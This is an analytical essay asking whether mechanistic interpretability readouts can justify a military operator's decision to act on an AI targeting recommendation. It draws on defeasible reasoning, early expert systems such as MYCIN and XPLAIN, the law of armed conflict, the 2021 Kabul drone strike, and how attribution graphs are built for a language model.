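# Mechanistic explanation versus justification when a military operator acts on an AI recommendation

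## Explaining an output and justifying it

Armed forces use AI systems to sort through images, signals and records and to propose what an object is or what to do about it. A proposal sent to a person who decides is a *recommendation*, and the person who receives it and acts on it, whether an analyst or a commander, is the *operator*. Many of these systems run on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules that someone wrote. Interpretability research studies what happens inside these networks, and its tools can now partly show which internal components led to a particular output.

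An operator who asks "why this building?" might want a mechanistic explanation or a justification. A *mechanistic explanation* describes which internal parts of a model caused an output, and how. A *justification* consists of the reasons and evidence that make it right to accept a claim or take an action. People probably confuse the two because everyday speech uses "why" for both. Whether a mechanistic explanation can serve even partly as a justification matters to anyone who has to decide on an attack, and philosophers and computer scientists have long asked versions of this question.

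### From the building to the decision

In a hypothetical case, a system combines satellite images, radio intercepts and a database of facilities, and recommends that the operator treat a two-storey building at the edge of a town as an active command post. The four-year-old database entry lists the building as a militia headquarters. A recent image shows antennas on the roof and a row of vehicles in the yard, and receivers have picked up frequent short transmissions from the site. The operator would see the same screen if the militia were still there or if it had left two years ago and the district ambulance service had moved in its dispatch office, which also needs antennas, vehicles and a radio.

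Several things have to go right between the building and the operator's decision. They form a chain:

world → recorded data → model input → internal computation → recommendation → decision

A sensor or a person records the world, and the record can be wrong from the start or become outdated. Software then converts the record into model input, and may crop an image badly or drop the date from a database entry. The network computes on whatever input it receives. Engineers choose the threshold and wording that turn its final numbers into a recommendation, and the wording "active command post" may overstate what a score of 0.91 supports. The operator comes last and may know things that the system lacks. For the early steps, the useful information is *provenance*, meaning where a piece of data came from, when someone recorded it and who has checked it. The operator needs more than a correct classification.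 The standard in the law of armed conflict is what a reasonably well-informed person in the commander's position would have concluded from the information available. The law also requires practicable precautions before an attack, including verifying the target.

Interpretability tools examine one link of this chain, the model's internal computation, and do not check whether the input is accurate. In both versions of the invented case, the model receives the same data and performs the same computation, so any tool that examines only the computation returns the same result. (If the system involves some randomness, the results have the same distribution.) However much such a tool improved, the operator could not use it to determine whether the militia or the ambulance service is in the building.

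That argument covers only errors that enter before the computation. If the network had mistaken water tanks for antennas, the error would be in the computation itself, which the tools do inspect, so they might detect it. They might also show that the output depended almost entirely on the old database entry, and a careful operator would then know which record to check.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take their account of mechanism from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. A good account of a mechanism also indicates how to change the phenomenon by intervening on the parts. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, borrows a motto from the same tradition, "explaining why by explaining how". In neural networks, the parts that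 researchers look for are usually *features*. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers can link to a concept, such as one that becomes active when an image contains rooftop antennas. Williams and colleagues warn that "feature" can mean either the internal pattern, which philosophers call the vehicle, or the thing in the world that the pattern represents, its content. This matters in targeting because a researcher who labels a pattern "military headquarters" has named its content, and the pattern can still be active when there is no headquarters.

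An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and their estimated influence on each other. Researchers compute a separate graph for each input they study. For the invented building, the graph might run from "antenna" and "parked vehicles" through "military headquarters" to the words "command post". A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activity. It usually returns a score. *Readout* here means whatever an interpretability tool produces about one output, such as a graph, a probe score or a description in words.

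### How a belief arose and what supports it

Philosophers distinguished the origin of a belief from its support long before neural networks were built. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that real thinking is vague and fluctuating and often skips steps that a full argument would need. He left the description of this thinking to psychology. The theory of knowledge, in his view, should replace the thinker's actual steps with a "rational reconstruction", a series of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. He illustrated the distinction with the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how the mathematician presents it to the public. He called the two settings the context of discovery and the context of justification.

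Reichenbach concluded that nobody can object to a reconstruction just because actual thinking does not follow it. He was writing about people, but by analogy, there might be a good argument for calling the building in the invented case a command post even if the network used a crude shortcut. A deserter's testimony and a week of watching couriers come and go would support the claim whatever the network did. Likewise, an orderly internal process, with sensible-looking features in a sensible order, is still a description of how the output came about.

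It would still be a mistake for an operator to ignore the mechanism altogether, and the philosopher John Pollock's work on defeat explains why. Most everyday reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that it gives real support to a conclusion that further information may force us to withdraw. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock distinguishes two ways a conclusion can lose its support. Suppose someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some are not. His report is a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to think the conclusion false. Then Simon, whom everyone trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still be right by luck, so Simon's statement is an *undercutting defeater*, information that removes a reason's support for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

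Both kinds can arise in the invented example of the building. A new photograph of ambulances in the yard would rebut the recommendation. Suppose instead that a readout shows the output depended almost entirely on a caption, "suspected HQ", that an earlier analyst had typed into the image file. The operator had taken the recommendation for a second opinion, but it was a repetition of the earlier analyst's guess. The building may still be a command post, but the recommendation is no longer a reason to think so, and discovering this required knowledge of the mechanism.

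Defeaters can themselves be defeated. On Pollock's account, Simon's remark defeats Herbert's report, and the original belief about white swans is justified again. In the same way, an operator who learns that an interpretability tool often misidentifies features has a reason to set its warning aside, and the recommendation recovers whatever support it had before. Pollock also describes temporal projection, the principle that one may reasonably believe something remains true if it was true earlier, until there is reason to think otherwise. Anyone who relies on the four-year-old database entry is using that principle. Whether it justifies relying on the entry depends on how quickly buildings in that town change hands, which an attribution graph does not help determine.

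### MYCIN, XPLAIN and the missing reasons

Sceptics about interpretability usually complain that its readouts are partial and approximate. Computer scientists have in effect tested what would happen if readouts were complete and exact, using programs much easier to read than a neural network. MYCIN, a 1970s program from Stanford University, helped physicians choose drugs against infections. It applied if-then rules that its builders had drawn from medical experts, and a physician could type WHY in response to any question it asked. In one session the program asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician typed WHY three times, and the program printed three rules, each showing what the previous answer was for. The last was Rule 543, under which corticosteroid treatment in a patient with bacterial meningitis is evidence for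 *E. coli*, with a weight of 0.4, and for two other organisms.

Explanations of this sort are faithful by construction. In *XPLAIN*, a paper on explanation in medical programs, Swartout (1983) noted that text produced directly from the code is bound to be consistent with it. MYCIN's trace did have gaps. The program tried its rules in the order its builders had entered them, and it could not explain why it settled one question before another. But more facts about the program could fill such gaps.

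A different kind of omission came to light when William Clancey, a member of the project, tried to teach medical students from the same rules with a tutoring program called GUIDON. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, works through one rule: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The reason for the rule is that the drug binds in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning. The program could truthfully report that it had applied the rule, but a student would still not know why the rule was a good one. A physician with a very sick child and no better drug available would also need to know that the harm to weigh was discoloured teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe similarly observed that a rule for combining two antibiotics left out the fact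 that the drugs work better together.

Clancey found that physicians very often could not justify rules they believed and followed. So a rule can be sound, and an expert can be right to use it, even when nobody present can give the reason. A reason can also satisfy people and be wrong. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has discredited that explanation, though it is still a useful way to remember the sign. An attribution graph might likewise convince an operator and be wrong.

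Swartout set out to supply the missing reasons. His test case was a program, developed at MIT, that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. The old version could print that it had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" (high blood calcium) to 0.75, but not the reason, which is that calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. The program ran well without that knowledge. In an earlier paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

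Swartout's remedy, XPLAIN, wrote the program afresh and recorded how it did so, so that explanations could come from the record rather than the finished program. Swartout gave it a *domain model* of causal facts, such as that low potassium makes the heart more excitable, and a set of *domain principles* about what to do. One principle ran roughly as follows: if a finding in the patient can cause the same danger as too much of the drug, check for it and reduce the dose if it is present. An automatic programmer matched the principle against the facts, found that high calcium and low potassium both fitted, and generated a step for each. When a physician asked why the program required the potassium level, XPLAIN could use the record to print the causal explanation.

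The work also exposed a mistake in the old program, which treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as one more condition that makes patients sensitive to digitalis, and cut the dose by a factor of 0.67. When myxedema would not fit the principle, Swartout went back to the medical literature. He found that the disease slows the kidneys' removal of the drug, so the drug builds up, but does not make patients more sensitive to it. The program should have handled myxedema in another part of the calculation. The old program's trace had reported the myxedema step accurately every time, and the step looked just like the calcium step, which was sound. The error came to light only when Swartout looked for the medical fact behind the step.

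So even perfect tracing would leave a gap between explanation and justification. A perfect trace of MYCIN would still lack the reason for the tetracycline rule, and a perfect trace of the old digitalis program would reproduce its error. XPLAIN narrowed the gap by drawing on knowledge from outside the program, but its justifications were only as good as that knowledge. They were also general. XPLAIN could give the reason for reducing the dose when potassium is low, but the laboratory had to establish whether the potassium figure belonged to this patient. In the invented building example, the operator likewise needs general grounds for thinking that antennas and vehicles indicate a headquarters in a town like this one, and specific grounds for thinking that the militia is there now.

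XPLAIN's remedy is hard to apply to neural networks because training does not record reasons. Any justification would have to be reconstructed from the finished network. Swartout doubted this approach for ordinary programs, because the analyst would need about as much knowledge of the subject as XPLAIN had, and the same code might fit several rationales. Clancey went further in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). He gave up the idea that a justification is an objective record of why a rule is correct, and argued that people can construct any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances change. For example, a rule that links rooftop antennas to headquarters may work well in open desert but badly in a town with an ambulance service.

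### When a readout counts as evidence

None of this shows that readouts are useless to an operator who wants to know whether a recommendation is right. Whether they help is an empirical matter, and there is a simple test for it. Odds of 4 to 1 that a recommendation is right mean four right ones for every wrong one. When a readout comes in, the odds change like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × (rate of the readout among right recommendations ÷ rate of the readout among wrong recommendations)

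Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations to treat a building as a command post are right, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. Suppose also that in 90% of the right cases, the attribution graph shows antennas and vehicles driving the output. If the graph shows the same thing in 90% of the wrong cases, it does so for 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, and the odds are still 4 to 1. The operator has learned how the system produced its output but has no new evidence about whether the building is a command post. If the graph shows this in only 30% of the wrong cases, the odds become 72 to 6, or 12 to 1, and the probability that the recommendation is right rises from 80% to about 92%. A readout can also lower the odds. If dependence on an old caption appears in 5% of the right cases and 40% of the wrong ones, the odds after seeing it are 4 to 8, and the recommendation is more likely wrong than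 right.

A readout of what drove an output helps justify it only if that readout is more likely when the output is correct than when it is wrong. The ratio of those two probabilities can be exactly one even when the readout is accurate, detailed and easy to follow. For example, antennas and vehicles would lead the system to label an ambulance dispatch office a headquarters, just as they would a real one.

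Undercutting defeaters fit into the same arithmetic. Suppose one in fifty of the buildings the system scans is a command post, so the odds are 1 to 49, and the recommendation raises them to 4 to 1. If a readout then shows that the system would have given the same output whatever stood on the site, the odds return to 1 to 49, even though nobody has learned anything new about who is inside.

The readout does not contain the two rates. To estimate them, someone must collect past recommendations, establish independently which were right, and count how often each kind of readout appeared. This is hard in war, because the truth about a building may come out only after a strike, or never. The past cases must also resemble the current one, since rates from desert outposts would mislead an operator looking at a town.

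### Three positions

People disagree about whether an operator needs to know how a system works to justify acting on its recommendation. One position is that tested performance is enough. This is an instance of what Pollock calls the statistical syllogism, in which we infer that a recommendation is right because nearly all the system's recommendations are, unless something defeats the inference. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a paper about automated decisions such as those on loans and job applications, Huang and Grote (2026) describe a similar standard approach in machine learning, where reliability rests on a track record regardless of how the model works inside. They also report the main difficulty, which is that models often test well and then fail in use, because conditions have changed or because the model relied on something incidental in its data.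 The second position is that knowing the mechanism helps. Its supporters hope to find such incidental cues before they do harm, and Rabiza expects mechanistic accounts to improve the prediction and control of AI systems generally. Critics cited by Huang and Grote reply that explanations are at best a sanity check and that there are safeguards that need fewer resources, such as detecting inputs unlike those in the training data. The third position is that mechanism is irrelevant, because the operator owes reasons about this building, and neither a causal history nor a success rate is a reason of that sort. Dishaw (2025) defends part of this view for automated decisions. Huang and Grote, who use "justification" for the defence of using a model at all, note that Dishaw disagrees and holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. Applied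 to targeting, this standard would require the operator to offer something like a recent picture of the yard, and a graph of the computation would not be an acceptable substitute.

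## What the law asks of a commander, and the Kabul strike of 2021

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is fairly specific about what an operator's reasons have to cover, starting with the target's status. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for as long as they do. Article 52 allows attacks on objects only if they contribute effectively to military action and their destruction offers a definite military advantage. In the invented example, the two-storey building would meet that test if it were a working militia headquarters but not if it were an ambulance dispatch office, and the rooftop antennas matter only as evidence of which it is.

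Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so an officer who has a week and a spare drone must check more thoroughly than one whose troops are under fire. The checking may start from an AI recommendation, but receiving one, even with a full account of how the model produced it, does not count as verification.

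A commander usually has some doubt about a target. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and Article 52 has a similar rule for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. The Protocol does not state how much doubt is enough. It can hardly mean any doubt at all, because then armies could almost never attack a fighter out of uniform. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that it would apply the rule about persons only where substantial doubt remained after assessing the available information. A score of 0.91 from an AI system does not settle whether there is too much doubt to attack, even if the system is right 91% of the time when it gives that score, because the Protocol sets no threshold.

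The last requirement is proportionality. Article 51 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) points out that the words "expected" and "anticipated" make this a rule about foresight. Proportionality also depends on getting the target's status right. If the building is an ambulance office, there is no military advantage to weigh, and a careful estimate of harm to the neighbours cannot correct the mistake.

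The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Its forces are still bound by customary law, which contains many of the same rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) casebook describes customary rules on the conduct of hostilities that parallel the Protocol's and cover wars against armed groups as well as wars between states. This matters for Kabul because the United States was fighting an armed group there, so the Protocol would not have applied directly even if the United States had ratified it.

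The main U.S. disagreement with the Protocol has been over how to treat cases of doubt. In August 2021, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual still said that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. Since a revision in July 2023, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is closer to the Protocol's rule but not identical to it, since an officer can have information indicating that a building is a headquarters and still have doubts.

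### Judging a decision by what was known

The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, set out how to assess such decisions in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Galić had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the reasonable commander standard. A commander who sincerely believed something foolish or left useful reports unread fails it. But the standard accounts for the commander's actual situation, including the time pressure and the gaps in the intelligence.

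The judgment also dealt with mistakes about who is a civilian. According to the ICTY's summary, where the victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The benefit of the doubt therefore goes to the person who might be hit before an attack, but to the accused at trial. A commander can escape conviction on evidence that should have stopped the attack, so an acquittal does not show that the attacker's reasons were good.

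The rule against hindsight is older than the Protocol. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic, retreating through northern Norway, ordered the evacuation and destruction of the province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not pursue him in the way he feared. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg concluded that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been militarily necessary, but it acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him at the time could have justified the order. Kwik and Van Engers similarly write that modern law does not penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith on mistaken but reasonable expectations, though it requires them to take account of everything they should have considered.

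### The white Corolla

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, where US forces were running an evacuation. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. On the morning of 29 August, drone crews spotted a white Corolla near a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K, and they followed it for about eight hours. They watched the driver make several stops, give other men lifts, handle a bag and load containers into the car. They inferred that he was working with ISIS-K and that the containers held explosives. Late in the afternoon he pulled into a courtyard a few kilometres from the airport. The strike cell, the team directing the operation, judged that an attack was imminent, and a drone fired a Hellfire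 missile at the car.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation based in California. Reporters from *The New York Times* reconstructed his day from security-camera footage and interviews. He had been driving colleagues and running errands for his employer, and the containers held water he was taking home. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike righteous. General Kenneth McKenzie, head of US Central Command, apologised on 17 September and called it a mistake.

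Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Inspector General of the Air Force, then reviewed the strike and presented his findings in November. He found that the people involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat to US forces at the airport, and that they had not violated any law, including the law of war. He attributed the outcome to errors in execution combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. Said also reported that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but that the child was easy to miss and the strike cell had not noticed. When reporters pressed him, he replied that the team's conclusion was not unreasonable given the information they had, but turned out to be incorrect.

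Every important reason for the strike was false, yet the official reviewer judged the decision reasonable. There is a good case for a standard that allows this, since a law that punished every honest error would require knowledge that nobody in a war has. But the finding of confirmation bias is hard to reconcile with that judgment. If the standard requires reasonable use of the available information, a team that interprets each new sighting to fit its first suspicion seems to fall short. Perhaps any reasonable team would have done the same three days after the airport bombing, or perhaps Said applied the standard generously. Outsiders could not tell, because the Pentagon released only a short summary of his report that November.

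An example with invented numbers shows how much damage this bias can do. Suppose the odds that a driver like this one is an attacker are 1 to 20, and analysts make four observations, each twice as likely if he is an attacker as if he is an aid worker. If the observations are independent, they multiply the odds by 16, to 16 to 20, or about 44%. Now suppose the last three looked suspicious only because the analysts already suspected him. They would have looked just as suspicious if he were an aid worker, so they don't change the odds. Only the first observation counts, and the odds are 2 to 20, or about 9%. The two situations would feel much the same to the people in the strike cell.

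A rule about doubt offers limited protection here, because confirmation bias removes the doubt. An analyst who is sure that a water container is a bomb has no doubt to resolve in the driver's favour. Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, such as giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging its conclusions. He also recommended better information sharing during operations and a review of how strike teams check for civilians before a strike. The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments, and in December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to discipline nobody.

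The confirmation bias finding explains how the team formed its belief, much as a mechanistic explanation shows how a model produced its output. The finding guided the remedies but did not change the legal result, which depended on what the team had believed and whether a reasonable team could have believed it.

### How much a commander must understand

The people in the strike cell could at least ask each other why they thought the containers held explosives. Lawyers disagree about what a commander must know when an AI system has done part of the interpreting.

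In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, draws on each of the main targeting rules to argue for prioritizing explainability. To distinguish fighters from civilians, a commander must make an honest and reasonable judgment about the facts, which is difficult without knowing the basis for the system's output. Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against a military advantage that shifts as the campaign changes, and a commander who cannot see how a system weighed them has lost some control over the decision. Sullivan's strongest argument is about precautions. He writes that it is hard to verify a target without knowing what information led the system to propose it and how the system weighed that information.

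Under the verification argument, the operator needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is what information went into the recommendation, which is largely a matter of provenance. An ordinary log could show that the headquarters label comes from a four-year-old database entry, without anyone examining the network's internals. The second is how the system weighed that information. A readout might help here by showing which record to check first, but someone would still have to check it. Kabul is a difficult case for the view that understanding the basis of a judgment brings the judgment close to the truth, because the strike cell knew what information it was using, had weighed it itself, and was still wrong.

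Sullivan's demand for explainability is also in tension with his view that neural networks work so differently from human thought that tracing their operations would not make them intelligible, however much mathematics the reader knew. If so, requiring explainability means using either simpler systems or approximate accounts of complex ones, and an approximate account needs testing before a commander can rely on it. He predicts that fielding systems nobody understands will inevitably lead to catastrophe, but offers no evidence on how often explained systems err compared with unexplained ones. His complaint about policy is easier to accept. NATO's first AI strategy listed explainability as a principle, whereas the US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI calls only for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

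*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that decision-support systems encourage officers to treat proportionality as a calculation. Dorsey's main example, which predates AI, is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" used by several militaries, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. A casualty estimate from the planning stage can anchor the commander's judgment even after new information has come in. She also expects officers to trust outputs too readily, to skip verification when a system produces long target lists, and to lose skills they no longer practise.

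These risks are plausible, and Dorsey acknowledges that such systems can also help protect civilians. But her policy note supports its psychological claims mostly with research from other settings, and it compares AI with a somewhat idealized picture of human judgment. In Kabul, the early report of a white Corolla seems to have anchored the analysts, and Said's findings concerned people interpreting video and intelligence, not an AI recommendation. Mechanistic explanation is also not an obvious remedy for the risks Dorsey describes. An officer who defers too readily to a score may defer even more readily if it comes with a persuasive diagram. Time to deliberate and a colleague whose job is to object would address the problem more directly.

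Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy describes a related danger in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). A system that looks for threats by analyzing how people walk may flag a civilian with a disability, because its training data included few people who move that way. If the output matches what the officer already suspected, the error will probably go unnoticed. This combines the Kabul problem with a machine error, and a readout could help. If it showed that the recommendation was based on the civilian's limp, the recommendation would lose most of its value as evidence that he is a fighter.

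In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) want designers to require explainability and auditability from the start, and they call models whose reasoning nobody can question "ill-suited for military decision-making". They give little argument for that claim, and it is unclear whether an attribution graph would count as letting someone question a model's reasoning. They argue more persuasively that a system may pass the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons and still contribute to unlawful attacks, because its speed and the number of targets it generates change how people work. Even a complete understanding of the system's network might not reveal this problem.

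The obvious reply to these critics is that commanders have always relied on sources whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Few officers could explain a radar's signal processing, and nobody can examine an informant's brain, but the law has never barred commanders from acting on such sources for that reason. If this reply is right, requiring more of a neural network is arbitrary.

The reply rebuts the claim that a commander must understand how a system works internally. It is a weaker defence of opaque recommendations in general, because armies have other kinds of knowledge about their sensors and informants. Technicians know what a radar measures and in what conditions it fails. A handler can ask an informant whether and when he saw the weapons himself, and can check his earlier reports against what turned out to be true. An AI recommendation also often claims more than a sensor does.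 A radar reports an object at a certain range, while the label "active command post" is close to a legal classification, and the operator may not know how the term is defined. The comparison with sensors and informants is fair where someone can supply equivalent knowledge about the AI system, including test results from similar conditions.

Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, show what happens when that knowledge is missing. Kwik and Van Engers report that one main contributor was a failure to look properly for the system's weaknesses during design, so the crews did not know about them and could not guard against them. A warning about the conditions in which the system misidentifies aircraft would have helped, and engineers could have supplied it long before the war. Kwik and Van Engers doubt that anyone can realistically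 analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. They would do interpretability work during development and testing, and pass the results to commanders as instructions and restrictions on use. Salmanowitz made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018). She wrote that explanations would not improve a weapon's ability to tell civilians from fighters, but that studying them in simulations could show the limits of that ability and help people decide which tasks to give the weapon.

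### Reasons for an attack and causes of a failure

Explanation has two legal uses. Before an attack, the law requires the decision to be supported by reasons about the target and the people near it. After a failure, investigators also need to know what caused it, and a mechanistic record is much better suited to showing that than to justifying an attack.

Suppose the operator in the invented example approved the strike, and it killed the ambulance dispatchers. Investigators might find that the network had misclassified water tanks as antennas, which would direct attention to the developer. They might instead find that it classified the image correctly but gave decisive weight to the old database entry. That would raise questions for whoever owned the data and failed to update it, and perhaps also for the developer who let an undated entry count for so much. Or they might find that the system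 had displayed a warning about the entry's age and that the operator dismissed it. The final recommendation could be worded identically in all three cases, so investigators could not distinguish them by the recommendation alone, but a record of the inputs, the computation and the display might let them do so.

Kwik and Van Engers explain that states have a legal duty to suppress violations of the law, which includes investigating what went wrong and preventing a repetition, and to prosecute the gravest breaches. Opacity hinders both. If the same software runs in many units, a fault that nobody can locate stays in all of them. In a criminal case, a user who had no idea how the system worked can plausibly defend themselves by claiming that the result was unforeseeable. Kwik and Van Engers were writing mainly about physical weapons, but the problem seems at least as serious for software that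 advises people, where more people are involved in each decision.

*United States v. Coscia*, a 2017 appeal decision, illustrates the difficulty of proving intent. A trader had used a program that manipulated markets by placing orders it was designed to cancel. The court could infer his intent largely because of testimony that he had asked for the program to be built that way. If he had only told a learning system to maximise profit, and it had discovered the trick itself, his intent would have been much harder to prove. Even if an internal record showed that the system had learned the trick, proving that the trader knew would require other evidence.

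The same limit applies to the ambulance office. A causal record can establish that the old entry caused the output, but someone still has to decide whose job it was to update the entry and whether the operator could have foreseen the problem. That depends on contracts, orders and training, and on what each person knew at the time. Learning the cause afterwards does not show that it was foreseeable, though it does give the next commander notice of the problem.

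A mechanistic finding can also enter the decision itself. Under the Galić standard, the commander must make reasonable use of the available information, which includes any findings the commander has been told about. If testing has shown that a system relies on outdated records and the commander knows this, approving a strike without checking the date of the records becomes harder to defend. Such a finding can make a recommendation unreasonable to rely on, but it cannot by itself make an attack reasonable, because it gives no information about who is in the building.

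### An argument from credit law

The same distinction arises in consumer credit law. The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive entitles people to a clear and comprehensible explanation when automated processing is used in assessing their creditworthiness, including the logic involved and its effects on the decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a technical account cannot satisfy this duty. Developers created explanation tools to debug and improve models. A refused applicant who learns that age contributed 40% towards the rejection may still not know whether the bank was entitled to use age or how to contest the result. He concludes that the right to explanation must include a legal justification, which connects the facts of the case to the relevant rules through an argument that the applicant and a supervisor can follow.

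He applies Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification to courts. People expect a judge to give reasons grounded in law and evidence, not to disclose the pattern of neurons that fired during deliberation. A judge who relies on an expert, as a bank relies on a scoring agency, cannot simply record in the judgment that the expert had decided.

Górski's reading is contested as an account of current law, and his argument is better taken as a proposal about what explanation duties are for. He calls his reading broad and reports that courts have often accepted much less. Under the EU's older data protection law, a court in Amsterdam and another in Austria required only the general weights that a system gives to different factors, with no account of the individual case.

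Its legal basis does not apply in war. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and Protocol I gives nobody a right to an explanation before an attack. The duty also has a different purpose. Górski wants applicants to know enough to correct an error or challenge the bank. Ahmadi had no chance to tell the strike cell that the containers held water. In targeting, the reasons go to a superior officer, a legal adviser or a later investigator, and the person with the most at stake never sees them.

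The comparison with expert evidence carries over rather well. A commander may give weight to a system's recommendation as a judge gives weight to an expert, but "the system identified it as a headquarters" is no more adequate than "the expert said so". The commander must be able to connect the recommendation to other facts about the building and to the legal test for attacking it. If anything, the demand is stricter in war, because Article 57 requires verification before the attack. A bank can reconsider a refusal next month, so a late justification still has some value there.

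Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, checked by a layer of expert rules, though he concedes that such models can present false information as fact. This is riskier in military use than in lending. A loan applicant can point out that a polished justification uses the wrong income figure, but when a commander receives a fluent, mistaken argument for attacking a building, the people inside can't correct it. The Kabul strike cell had a coherent story that connected the car, the bag and the containers, and it was wrong about all three. The cell could easily have turned that story into a written justification that afternoon.

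## What an attribution graph shows about a simple factual answer

Researchers can inspect the computation inside a neural network, which nobody can do with the reasoning that led a strike cell to mistake water containers for explosives. An attribution graph is one of the most detailed accounts they can give of a single output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In the paper's introductory example, the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The task is very different from targeting, but anyone can look up the answer, which makes it easier to separate what the graph establishes from what the reader already knew.

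### How researchers build the graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one token at a time. It has many layers, each with two main components. *Attention* moves information between token positions, so that what the model computes at "Dallas" can affect what it computes at the end of the sentence. The *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, processes the information at each position with a large set of simple units called neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes MLPs hard to interpret directly.

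Ameisen and colleagues get round this by training a substitute for the MLPs, a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose units are features. Each feature reads the network's internal state at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They train the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP outputs while keeping few features active at once. Because so few are active at a time, researchers can label each feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the passages that activate it. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstructions had a normalised error of about 22%.

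Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model* that can run by itself. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though these were prompts that the original got right without being very confident. A replacement that differs this often is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer, so the researchers build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. This model adds an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the real MLP output. It also keeps the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each position draws on the others, and the scaling factors keep the network's numbers within range.

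The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly by construction. As the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, its error terms make up for whatever the transcoder fails to capture. These terms are specific to one input, so the two models behave identically only on that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

With attention and scaling fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear, and researchers can calculate the strength of each arrow in the graph:

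edge weight = activation of the source feature × its effective linear influence on the target feature

The influence term adds up all the direct paths from source to target, including those that run through the frozen attention. A feature's incoming edges sum to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and an influence of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.4 on the same feature, and an error term contributes −0.2. The total input is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.4) − 0.2 = 3. If the threshold is 1, the "Austin" feature becomes active, with two-thirds of its total input coming from "Texas".

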